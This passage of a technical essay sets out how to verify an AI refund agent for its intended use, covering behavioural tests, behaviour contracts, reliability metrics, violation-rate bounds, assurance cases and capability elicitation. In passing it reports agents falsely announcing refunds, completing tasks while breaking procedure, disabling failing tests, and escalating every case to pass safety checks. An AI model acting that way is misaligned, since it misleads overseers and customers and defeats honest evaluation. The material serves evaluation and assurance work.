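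Nolte and colleagues class the competencies as capabilities in the systems engineering sense, because each combines a potential, an outcome and a level of performance, so the competencies are not purely behavioural. The practice therefore supports starting from behaviour, but it doesn't show that engineers can leave abilities out. The last step is also unfinished. Engineers still find it hard to break down a safety measure for the whole car into pass marks for its parts, and Nolte and colleagues offer their approach as a starting point.

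### Tests of action, context and strategy

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue that evaluators should study AI agents as scientists study people and animals, by observing them, changing their surroundings and interpreting what they do. In one of their invented examples, two customer-service agents each have five minutes to resolve a complaint. Agent A asks questions, acknowledges the customer's frustration and works out a solution. Agent B immediately offers compensation, such as a full refund. Both customers say they are satisfied, so the agents get the same score, but Agent B may encourage people to complain for money.

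Cherep, Singh and Maes state the problem formally. Let $M(\pi)$ be the score of an agent π, and $\psi(\pi)$ a property of its conduct that the shop cares about. The score fails to identify the property if two agents can have

$$M(\pi_A) = M(\pi_B) \quad \text{but} \quad \psi(\pi_A) \ne \psi(\pi_B)$$

A behavioural test adds a measurement, B, taken from the agents' traces, which must differ whenever the property does:

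$$\psi(\pi_A) \ne \psi(\pi_B) \;\Rightarrow\; B(\pi_A) \ne B(\pi_B)$$

For the two customer-service agents, B could be how the number of conversation turns changes with the difficulty of the complaint. An agent that behaves the same way for trivial and complicated complaints is probably following a script.

Cherep, Singh and Maes want tests to cover action, context and strategy. The trace shows the agent's actions. To test the effect of context, an evaluator changes only one feature of the surroundings. In earlier work, Cherep and colleagues intercepted the pages of a shopping site to alter prices, ratings and nudges, and found that leading agents were far more sensitive to all three than human shoppers. An evaluator has to infer strategy from a series of choices. In another experiment by Cherep and colleagues, agents often relied on brittle shortcuts that did not always affect their payoffs.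 Cherep, Singh and Maes also recommend testing agents together, because a cautious agent may take more risks when it has competitors.

Cherep, Singh and Maes argue that the way an agent reaches its results is often the most reliable evidence of what will happen when conditions change. This matters even to a shopkeeper who cares only about results, because Agent B's generosity could become expensive once customers learn about it. The argument is persuasive for actions and context, which an evaluator can record or control. Inferring a strategy is different because it means proposing an explanation of the conduct, which brings back some of the theory that behaviour requirements seemed to make unnecessary.

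### A contract for an agent

Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes a format for writing behaviour requirements down. It adapts "design by contract", an approach to conventional software in which each component has stated preconditions and guarantees. Song's *behaviour contract* has five parts:

$$b = (C, I, A, V, G)$$

C is the context, including who is asking and what evidence the agent must have, which for the refund agent would be the order record and the current policy. I is the input, here a refund request. A is the set of acceptable outcomes, such as a correct payment, a justified refusal or a referral. V is the procedure that grades a trace. G contains the limits on time, cost and tool calls, and the absolute security prohibitions.

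Each rule has a permanent identifier, and each test scenario lists the rules it covers, so the staff can see which tests to rerun when the shop changes its policy or its supplier replaces the model. The grading procedure combines program checks with judgements by a language model, and returns pass, fail or indeterminate. An indeterminate verdict on a safety rule counts as a failure.

Song also insists that an agent must not treat a failure to retrieve evidence as proof that something doesn't exist. If the shop's order database times out, an agent that concludes "no such order" would refuse a valid claim. The contract requires the agent to withhold a decision or pass the case to staff, and to name the evidence it could not get. An agent that did this too readily would be useless, so Song counts *avoidable abstentions*, cases where the agent had everything it needed and still declined to decide.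 Limiting these prevents an agent from passing its safety tests by escalating every case.

Only one of the paper's two case studies reports results from running software. Song wrote a function that divides a demand for power among data centres and compared two versions of it, neither containing a language model, in three scenarios. When one site's record was missing, the ordinary version treated that site's capacity as zero and reported a false shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version that followed the contract reported insufficient evidence.

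The other case study concerns an agent that approves product reviews, with numbers Song constructed as an illustration. A change to the prompt raises the overall pass rate from 91% to 93.5% but lets through three reviews containing personal data, so the contract blocks the release. The paper explains how a contract would work but does not measure whether contracts improve the behaviour of language-model agents. Song says the most important next step is a controlled study with a real model.

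### Reliability compared with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues did measure real agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers who want refunds, changes and cancellations. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

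Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. They asked each agent how confident it was in its work, and used GPT-4o to look for broken rules in the traces. From all this they calculated 12 metrics in four groups:

| Group | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources |
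| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool failures, changes of format and rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

The formula for consistency of outcome shows how this differs from accuracy. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a task, its consistency on that task is

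$$c = (2p - 1)^2$$

and its overall score is the average of c over all the tasks.

An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1 for consistency. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of five on every task is just as accurate, but scores 0.04. The shop could use the consistent agent by not giving it the claims it gets wrong. The inconsistent agent could give different answers to two customers with identical claims.

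Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while overall reliability (the average of consistency, robustness and predictability) rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, by the vendor causaLens, quotes yearly rates for GAIA from an earlier preprint of the study, which covered 14 models. Accuracy improved by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03, on scales from 0 to 1. The researchers later corrected an error in the preprint's account of outcome consistency and revised the study, so these rates may not match the published version.

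The groups improved unevenly. Consistency of outcome stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools well, but some did much worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed.

Safety is the measure closest to what the shop would write into a behaviour requirement, and the results there are better. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters. On τ-bench, the most recent leading models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones. The most common violation in every model was an incorrect charge or refund. The study is good evidence that accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring conduct, but it doesn't show that newer agents haven't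 improved at following rules.

One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, but point out that current agents are far from it. They also acknowledge that they tested only two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software, and that the language model they used to judge safety can make mistakes.

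### How many clean runs are enough

Twenty-six tasks with five runs each make 130 runs. Suppose an agent broke no rules in any of them. To see how much this proves, let v be the true probability that the agent breaks a rule in a run, and assume that runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs is $(1-v)^n$. The 95% upper bound on v is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

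$$(1-v)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-v)$ is close to $-v$ when v is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. For the refund agent, with its 50,000 requests a year, the bound gives these figures:

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2.3% | about 1,150 |
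| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

So 3,000 clean runs are just enough to support the shop's limit of one bad payment in 1,000. A larger retailer with 20,000 requests a month could have the same clean record and still see 20 violations every month. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 clean runs, or seven months of the shop's traffic. A single violation in 3,000 runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

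To pass Song's release tests, an agent must obey every safety rule in all three to five repeats of each test case. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of runs would pass five repeats of one case about 95% of the time, and 20 such cases, or 100 runs, about 37% of the time. The tests will catch frequent violations, but a perfect result is weak evidence that rare ones are absent.

Repeated tests also tend to be less informative than new ones. If the shop runs 600 requests five times each, it has 3,000 runs but only 600 different requests, which may never include an unusual kind of claim that the agent mishandles. Only one request in 2,000 exceeds £200, or 25 a year, so testing the referral rule on 3,000 of them would take 120 years of real traffic. The shop will have to write most of them itself. The bound then applies to requests like the invented ones, and only if the agent behaves in use as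 it did in the tests. A formal proof would avoid sampling, but *SoK* considers this impractical at present for whole systems that contain a large language model, and recommends monitoring them as they run.

### Cases that nobody listed

Critics of behaviour requirements object that no list of rules can cover every case. For example, a shop's limit on each payment doesn't stop its AI agent from splitting a large refund into smaller payments. If the shop adds a rule against three payments in a row, the agent can wait a day between them.

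The shop can state a general property instead of describing each trick. For every order, the agent's payments must never total more than £200 unless staff have approved the excess. This covers any number of payments over any period, including ways of splitting them that nobody has thought of. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* gives a similar pattern, in which an irreversible action on any object requires earlier approval for that object. If the shop later lets the agent cancel subscriptions, this pattern will cover cancellations as soon as somebody marks them as irreversible. The rule on totals requires both a language that can add up payments across runs and a log that links them to the order.

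General properties answer much of the objection, but they cover only the kinds of harm their writers anticipated. An agent that never overpays can still give a customer a false reason for a refusal. "Never mislead a customer" would cover that, but a program cannot check it the way it checks a total of payments. Testers can also have a broad goal and still not know what to test. In the driving example, the goal of preventing collisions covered the hidden pedestrian, but the engineers still had to realise that the car needed to handle hidden areas.

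Song concedes that an agent can pass every test and still fail in a way the contract doesn't cover. Song therefore proposes comparing every live run with the contract and the scenarios, and having experts examine groups of runs that match none of them. The experts can then add a scenario or correct the contract. Song also makes every failure in use a permanent test case, which nobody may remove just to get a new version to pass.

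## The case for combining the two to verify an intended use

The combined approach uses both kinds of requirement because neither is enough alone. An agent that passes every request to staff breaks no prohibition but doesn't do its job, and an agent that can apply the refund policy perfectly may still pay an angry customer who has no valid claim. Meeting the capability floors shows that the agent can do the job, and meeting the behaviour requirements shows that it does so acceptably. Ceilings and permissions limit the harm a failure can do, because testing won't rule out every failure.

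Tests of real agents suggest that neither kind of requirement can replace the other. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 systems on 555 simulated business tasks. Each task had its own checks, and an agent succeeded only if it passed all of them. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the agents obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but passed every check in only 66.8%. So in about a quarter of these trials, the agent broke no prohibition but failed another check.

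The opposite failure, in which an agent completes the task but breaks the required procedure, is also common. *Beyond Task Completion* found it in between 27% and 78% of the successes reported by τ-bench, the simulated customer-service test. These shares are uncertain because GPT-5 judged the runs and was also one of the three models under test. A manual review of 131 cases also found flaws in the benchmark, including contradictory scoring. But even 27% would be far too high for a shop that had looked only at success rates.

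### From a stated use to a list of requirements

The procedure starts with a written statement of the intended use. The shop's statement might read, "Decide refund requests from customers who write in English, under the current policy, up to £200 per order, and refer everything else to staff." It should also explicitly exclude uses such as handling exchanges or claims that a product injured somebody. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for organisations that deploy agents, counts this step as complete only when someone has formally approved the scope, its limits, the events that send a case to a person, and a named owner. Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, also want the statement to name a credible alternative, such as conventional software or human staff. Without an alternative to compare with, the shop can't tell whether deciding 95% of requests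 correctly is good.

Next, the shop lists the agent's tasks, from finding the order to explaining the decision, and the conditions under which it operates. The shop should record how often each condition occurs, because the test runs need to contain them in similar proportions.

The demands of the tasks determine the floors. Suppose the shop rates a sample of past claims and finds 99% at demand level 3 or below. A floor at level 3 then covers nearly all the work, and staff can handle the rest. The required success rate depends on how serious mistakes are and on the alternative. At 95%, the agent could make 2,500 wrong decisions a year on 50,000 requests. That would be poor if experienced staff got 99% right, but acceptable if they got 94%. The shop also needs a separate floor for reading photographs, since an agent that misses a cracked screen will misapply even a simple clause.

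The shop derives duties and prohibitions from the ways the agent could do harm. Cuneo and colleagues recommend tracing each harmful scenario from its cause to the person it affects. For example, a database timeout could lead the agent to refuse a valid claim, so the shop requires it to refer cases to staff until the database recovers. Banerjee and colleagues describe an agent that tells a customer it has issued a refund but never calls the refund tool. The shop can prohibit the agent from announcing a payment that the payment system hasn't confirmed.

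For the most expensive failures, the shop adds ceilings or permissions. A useful ceiling would be that the agent cannot exploit a flaw in the payment software, but evidence for this is hard to get. Permissions are easier to check. The World Economic Forum recommends stricter limits on irreversible actions and suggests spending caps. If the average refund is £40, the shop's 137 requests a day cost at most about £5,500, so a cap of £10,000 a day leaves room for busy periods. If the agent starts paying everyone who asks, the cap limits losses through the payment tool to £10,000 a day until somebody notices.

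Cuneo and colleagues advise enforcing important prohibitions, where feasible, in ways that don't depend on how the agent interprets them. The payment tool should therefore apply the cap itself, because an instruction in the agent's prompt would be a behaviour requirement that the agent might break.

### Evidence for the refund agent

Each requirement then needs its own evidence. To test a capability floor, the shop gives the agent a fair chance to succeed, with good instructions and working tools. To test a behaviour requirement, it runs the agent under the conditions expected in use, including when things go wrong. It can test a permission without the agent, by sending forbidden payments straight to the payment tool. The shop should set the pass marks before seeing any results, and record which version of the agent it tested.

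Tests should also check the state of the shop's records after each run. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' runs, the agent's reply, its actions and their order all passed, but the agent had processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Only a check of the customer's loyalty points, which stood at 310 instead of 155, revealed the mistake.

The table sets out the whole case for the refund agent, using invented results. The limits in the fourth column are one-sided 95% confidence bounds, calculated with the 3/n rule for runs with no failures.

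| Requirement | Kind | Test | Result | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the policy correctly to at least 95% of level-3 claims | Floor | 600 past level-3 claims, compared with answers agreed by staff | 582 correct (97%), so the true rate is at least 95.6% | Success on rare kinds of claim, such as gift vouchers |
| Tells damaged goods from undamaged ones in at least 95% of photographs | Floor | 600 past photographs, half showing damage | 585 correct (97.5%), so at least 96.2% | Success on edited or AI-generated photographs |
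| Handles at least 95% of all requests correctly, counting a needless referral as a mistake | Duty | 3,000 requests from September to November, replayed in a copy of the shop's systems with a language model playing the customer | 2,890 correct (96.3%), so at least 95.7% | Performance after Christmas, and with real customers |
| Pays only against a qualifying order that it has looked up | Prohibition | A program checks the same 3,000 traces | No violations, so at most 0.1% | Absence of rarer violations |
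| Never announces a payment that the payment system hasn't confirmed | Prohibition | A language model compares replies with the payment log in the same 3,000 traces, and staff check a sample | No violations found, so at most 0.1% if the grader is right | Absence of false statements that the grader missed |
| Refers every request above £200 | Duty | 3,000 large requests, mostly invented | All referred, so at most 0.1% missed | Whether real large requests resemble the invented ones |
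| Refers the case when the order database is down, at least 99.5% of the time | Duty | 1,000 requests with the database switched off | All referred, so at most 0.3% missed | Behaviour when the database returns wrong data |
| Cannot find and exploit a flaw in the payment software | Ceiling | Security specialists spend two weeks trying to get the agent to do it | No success | Whether better prompts or further training would bring out the ability |
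| May pay at most £200 per order without staff approval, and £10,000 a day in total | Permission | Engineers send 400 forbidden payments to the tool, including split payments and repeats after a timeout | Tool rejects all 400 | Absence of other routes, such as persuading staff |

Suppose these results come from a second round of testing. In the first round, while the database was down, the agent told four customers that their orders didn't exist. The engineers fixed the problem by making the look-up tool return a clearer error message. They then had to repeat all the tests, because the earlier results were for a version they no longer planned to use.

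The ceiling is the weakest entry because two weeks without a successful attack, though some evidence, can't cover every method of elicitation. The shop therefore relies mainly on the permission and should keep the payment software's code and credentials out of the agent's reach.

### Combining the two rates

The shop wants to know how often the agent handles a request correctly while also obeying the rules. Suppose it knows only that the agent handles at least 95% of requests correctly, and that it obeys all the rules in at least 99.9% of runs. Let A be the event that a run ends correctly and B the event that the agent breaks no rule during it. Then

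$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) \ge 1 - \Pr(\text{not } A) - \Pr(\text{not } B) \ge 1 - 0.05 - 0.001 = 0.949$$

In 1,000 runs, at most 50 give a wrong result and at most one breaks a rule. Even if no run does both, at most 51 fail, so at least 949 are both correct and compliant.

This bound holds whether or not the two kinds of failure are independent. If they are independent, multiplying the rates gives 94.905%, which is hardly different from the bound. The relationship between failures matters more when the rates are lower. An agent that is correct in 80% of runs and compliant in 80% could be both in anywhere from 60% to 80% of them.

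With rates like those, it is better to measure the joint rate directly. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a paper on agents that use the web, does this with a measure called *Completion under Policy*:

$$\mathrm{CuP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i P_i$$

Here $C_i$ is 1 if the agent completes task i, $P_i$ is 1 if it complies with the security policy, and each is 0 otherwise. Their product is 1 only when the agent does both. The refund shop can score its runs the same way, because it checked correctness and the two prohibitions on the same 3,000 runs. All 2,890 correct runs had no detected violations, so the shop estimates the joint rate at 96.3%.

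The first floor in the table can't be used directly in this calculation because it covers only the claims that the agent attempts, while the bound requires a rate for all runs. The shop therefore also tested ordinary requests and counted needless referrals as mistakes.

Statistical uncertainty adds up the same way failures do. If the shop has 95% confidence in each of the two rates, it can have at least 90% confidence that both hold. To reach 95% for the pair, it needs 97.5% for each.

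The 94.9% applies only to the conditions the shop sampled. Its runs came from the autumn, so they do not support any figure for the week after Christmas. Suppose 2,000 requests arrive that week, many about unwanted gifts, and the agent handles only 80% of them correctly. It would make 400 mistakes, compared with 100 at a 95% success rate.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. It gives the reasons for relying on the agent, which test results alone don't provide. The shop's main claim might be that the agent decides refund requests acceptably in its stated use, and that its failures can cost at most £10,000 a day through the payment tool. Narrower claims about ability, conduct and permissions would support the main claim, each backed by entries in the table.

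The case also needs a reason to think that the narrower claims together establish the main one. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) bases confidence in a conclusion on this justification as well as on each premise. The shop's justification is its analysis of tasks and harms. If that analysis overlooked customers who send somebody else's order number, the conclusion could be false even if all the premises were true.

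Some engineers quantify their confidence in the whole case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) defines the *doubt* in a claim as one minus the confidence in it, and notes that doubt in the main claim is at most the sum of the doubts in the claims beneath it. This is the same inequality as before, applied to beliefs instead of runs. With 20 claims at 98% confidence each, the method guarantees only 60% confidence in the conclusion, and with 50 such claims it guarantees none.

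As *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out, a more thorough case can get a lower score because it contains more claims. A shop that compared suppliers by this score would reward those that left out awkward claims. The score is useful as a cautious lower bound and for finding the weakest claims, but it ranks cases poorly.

### Repeating the check after a change

When the agent changes, the shop needs new evidence, and how much it needs depends on what changed. If the supplier replaces the model, the shop has to repeat every test that involves the agent, although the tests of the payment tool remain valid. If only the returns period changes, the shop can update the expected answers in its tests and rerun the tests of correctness. Adding a tool for arranging exchanges would change the intended use itself, so the shop would have to start again from the written statement.

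In Cuneo and colleagues' example, a bank connects its AI assistant to a new source of bills. The bank must repeat its checks on security, privacy and quality, but it can reuse its evidence about payment approvals if payments still follow the same path. They add that permission to use an agent in one setting doesn't transfer to another just because some of the evidence does.

Customers' behaviour can also change while the software stays the same. If word spreads that the agent accepts blurred photographs, more people will send them, and the autumn sample will no longer resemble the shop's traffic. The shop should therefore compare live requests with the test set and have staff recheck some of the agent's decisions. It can't rely on complaints to reveal errors, since a customer who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to report it.

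### Three published schemes

Three recent schemes combine requirements about ability and conduct in different ways.

The first comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. MLCommons (2025) asked its community which evaluations they would need to decide whether to launch an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. In response, *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) sets out a sequence of levels that an agent moves up separately for each kind of task. The last column of the table gives the equivalent of each level in the terms used here.

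| Level | What the agent must show | Nearest kind of requirement |
|---|---|---|
| R0, Research Grade | It may be able to solve the task | Preliminary evidence for a floor |
| R1, Capable | It "can solve the task" in usual circumstances | Floor |
| R2, Bounded | It "will not act outside its intended tasking" | Prohibition |
| R3, Confidential | It will not reveal confidential information | Prohibition |
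| R3, Controlled | The user can control it | Duty to obtain consent and accept a veto |
| R3, Robust | It can handle more challenging situations | Higher floor |
| R4, Secure | Attackers cannot misuse or compromise it | Prohibition that holds under attack |
| R5, Reliable | It behaves in a consistent and helpful way | Duty |

The order of the levels saves money because an incapable agent isn't tested any further. McGregor and colleagues argue that few people will care whether an agent stays within its task if it can't do the task. In an MLCommons illustration, a fictional agent called InventoryAI scores 95% on a research benchmark but only 54% at the Capable level, so it is "not eligible" for the later tests. Stopping there makes sense for a buyer choosing among products, but less sense for a shop that already uses an incapable agent, because that agent can still leak customer records.

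McGregor and colleagues argue that research benchmarks can show that an agent is incapable but not that it is capable, because an agent may do well by exploiting the benchmark's structure. By Harding and Sharadin's standard, the claim about incapability is too strong, since poor elicitation can also cause a low score. The argument is still a sensible rule for deciding which benchmarks are worth building. McGregor and colleagues' example of a Capable result is that customers successfully make bookings 99.9% of the time. This is a success rate under usual conditions, so the Capable level measures conduct as well as ability.

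A refund agent would need to reach R4 before the shop could use it, because some customers will try to cheat it from the first day and the scheme doesn't cover resistance to them until that level. So far, the scheme has had little practical testing. As of December 2025, McGregor and colleagues had real results only for R0, taken from public leaderboards for airline booking, retail orders, mobile phone support and running a vending machine. They had not moved any task up to R1, although they thought the vending results might justify it. They also hadn't tested whether agents that reach higher levels cause fewer problems in use.

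*AI-GRACE* starts from the organisation instead of the agent. Its procedure for deriving requirements has five steps:

1. Choose an objective, a legal or other obligation, or a serious risk, and state the outcome it requires.
2. Specify what the organisation must demonstrate before relying on the agent, what it must constrain during operation, and what evidence it must keep.
3. Identify the technical capabilities and services needed to do this.
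4. Set the acceptance criteria, the scope, the owners and the place of each capability in the system.
5. Assess the available products and record any gaps.

"Capabilities" in these steps mostly means things the organisation can provide, such as a way to evaluate agents or block payments. Requirements on the agent's own ability and conduct are among the things to demonstrate before deployment. Each capability gets one of four ratings: sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The last rating keeps the organisation from assuming that a tool it has bought will work.

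Cuneo and colleagues apply the method to a fictional bank whose assistant would explain bills and arrange payments. The tests of task quality resemble floors, since the assistant must resolve requests at least as well as the bank's conventional service, with fewer interactions and no higher total cost. Behaviour requirements cover false claims of completion and harmful guidance. The bank also plans a permission step in which the customer approves the exact payee and amount, and any later change invalidates the approval. Because the agent-specific tests and controls don't exist yet, the bank approves further engineering but not deployment. Cuneo and colleagues state that the method "has not been empirically validated" and propose comparing it with organisations' existing practice on matched cases.

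*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the third scheme, written for the US Department of Defense. It starts with the top-level claim that, throughout its lifecycle, the system "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" while operating within its defined scope. Developers divide this claim into narrower ones and gather evidence for each. For the refund agent, the intended outcomes would lead to floors and duties, and the unacceptable risks would lead to prohibitions, ceilings and permissions. The defined scope corresponds to the operating conditions.

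The work has three phases. In the first, developers describe the need and the system, define the claims and plan the evidence. In the second, they test, improve and retest the system until the responsible people accept the assurance case. In the third, they monitor the system in use and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear. The framework sets no pass marks and lets developers choose the test methods. Kapusta and colleagues report no trial of the framework and say that practical use will require more detail.

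The three schemes show that people in industry, universities and government have independently found reasons to ask for both kinds of evidence. None has yet been shown to help organisations make better decisions about AI agents.

### What the combined argument takes for granted

The shop's conclusion that its agent is fit for the stated use rests on six premises:

1. The test runs resemble the runs the agent will meet in use, in both kind and proportion.
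2. The agent behaves in use as it did in the tests.
3. The graders reach the right verdicts.
4. The shop uses the same version of the agent that it tested, with the same tools and settings.
5. The permissions work, and the agent has no way around them.
6. An agent that meets all the requirements would serve the intended use.

Grading errors can make the whole table unreliable. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) examined a benchmark that scores airline tasks by changes to a database, so its official score misses violations made only in words, such as promising a forbidden action. A separate check of the agents' statements flagged 15.0% of the passing runs in one set and 9.9% in another. These figures are upper bounds, but if the shop's grader missed such violations in just 1% of runs, the true violation rate would be ten times the shop's limit.

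Permissions often depend on people. The shop's limit of £200 per order has an exception for refunds that staff approve, so it protects the shop only if staff examine those requests properly. The World Economic Forum warns that reviewers tire and start to defer to an agent's recommendations, especially when they have many cases to review. It suggests rotating reviewers and regularly giving them cases with known answers.

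The shop cannot establish the sixth premise by testing the agent against its requirements, because the premise is about the requirements themselves, so the procedure provides verification but not validation. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a report on AI safety research priorities, also treats verification and validation as separate tasks.

Suppose the shop wanted the agent because slow refunds were driving customers away. The agent could meet every requirement in the table and still lose customers, perhaps because its correct refusals are curt or elderly customers can't work out how to upload a photograph. To find out, the shop would have to run a trial and compare repeat purchases, complaints and total costs with those under its human staff. If the agent did worse, the test results would still be correct, but the shop would need to rewrite the requirements.

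## Whether tests can show that a system lacks an ability

The shop's evidence was weakest for the ceiling on the agent's abilities. Security specialists had tried for two weeks to get the agent to exploit a flaw in the payment software, and failed. A single success would have shown that the agent had this ability, but their failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may lack the ability or the specialists may have missed the prompt, tool or extra training that would bring it out.

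How much a failed attempt proves depends on the chance, r, that the specialists would have succeeded if the agent did have the ability. Let h be the probability that the shop gave to the agent having it before the test. By Bayes' rule, the probability afterwards is

$$\Pr(\text{ability} \mid \text{no success}) = \frac{h(1-r)}{h(1-r) + (1-h)}$$

Suppose h is 0.2. The probability falls to about 1% if r is 0.95, but only to 11% if r is 0.5 and 18% if r is 0.1. The shop has no good way to measure r. It could ask the specialists to test another agent that definitely has the ability, but they might find that agent easier to work with.

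A floor doesn't raise this problem, because the shop needs only one arrangement that works. If a better one exists, the agent is merely more able than the shop thinks.

### Lower bounds on ability

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a system's ability but not an upper bound. Evaluators who see a system complete a task learn that it can do at least that much, but when it fails, they have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of it. Further training or a better *scaffold*, the software that runs a model as an agent, might turn the failure into a success.

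GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. A Google team then built a new scaffold, Project Naptime, with which the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. A regulator with a ceiling of 10% would have approved the model based on the first result.

A system may also learn a missing skill during the task. The refund agent might fail to exploit the payment software because it doesn't know the software's commands, then succeed after a customer pastes the manual into a message.

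Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception. If the worry is that people will misuse a model, evaluators only need to find what people could get it to do. If the model fails a test, that is good evidence that attackers couldn't get it to succeed either, as long as the evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out its abilities. Developers can help by giving evaluators a version without safety training, or by letting them fine-tune the model. Evaluators lose this advantage if somebody publishes or steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The exception also doesn't cover a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator discovered.

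Tests can also overstate the lower bound on a model's ability. A model can succeed by finding the answers online or disabling a test it is failing, so evaluators have to check how it succeeded. Even genuine success on a standard test may not carry over to real tasks.

### How evaluators bring out an ability

In July 2026 a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published guidance on elicitation, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026, describing its practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. In outline, the procedure goes like this:

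1. State why the evaluation is needed and define the ability precisely.
2. Divide the test items into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.
3. Try the model by hand on the exploratory items and read its answers to see why it fails.
4. Adjust the prompts and settings on the tuning set, recording each change, the reason for it and its effect.
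5. Choose a configuration and run it on the final set, which nobody may look at during tuning.
6. Keep the full logs, including the settings that the evaluators discarded, and report the result with its uncertainty.

Evaluators can vary the wording and format of the task, the randomness of the model's output, how long the model reasons and how many attempts it gets. They should also record which company ran the model, since some providers compress models or reduce the amount of text they can handle. For the shop's ceiling, the specialists should switch off safeguards where they can, because a refusal is poor evidence that the agent couldn't have done the task.

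Too little tuning makes a model look less able than it is. For example, the model may give the right answer in a format that the grading program rejects. Too much tuning on the same items makes a model look more able than it is. Suppose the shop's engineers try 50 prompts on the same 200 claims, and the agent's true success rate is 93% with every prompt. If the errors under different prompts are independent, the best prompt will typically score about 97%, and the agent will appear to meet its 95% floor. Testing that prompt on new claims would expose the mistake.

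When a requirement sets a ceiling on an ability, successes during tuning count as well as those in the final test. If the agent breaks into the payment software while the specialists are still adjusting prompts, it has failed, unless their prompt told it where the flaw was. The final test set must also be large. If the shop plants 40 flaws in a copy of the software and keeps nine for the final test, exploiting none of the nine is still compatible with a success rate of up to 28% on similar flaws, and this limit applies only to the configuration tested.

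Documentation matters because, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues, a claim about a model's capabilities that omits how testers elicited them is only a claim about a test configuration. The guidance covers automated tests of models and leaves most problems specific to agents to other documents, although the International Network thinks many of the same practices apply to agents. The shop would still need its own rules for testing scaffolds and tools.

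### How far elicitation moves a score

The UK AI Security Institute reports that elicitation can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. Two studies from June 2026 measured the effect of elicitation on recent models.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with a higher limit than usual on tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). They also summarised a model's earlier work when it grew too long, and let the models submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, the models learned whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain over scores at the usual token limit.

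| Benchmark | Usual limit | New limit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

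The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Still, an upper limit set a few points above a model's usual score on either benchmark would often have been too low.

McFadyen and colleagues also measured whether scores were still rising when the tokens ran out. If y(T) is the score after T tokens, the slope at the limit is

$$g = \frac{y(T) - y(T/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

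in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the curve flat if g is below 1. A model that scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million has a slope of about 10, so the test plainly stopped too early. On a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's complaint that evaluators can't tell when they have done enough. A rising curve shows that they haven't, but a flat curve is weaker evidence that they have because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, another scaffold or another way of using the tokens might still help.

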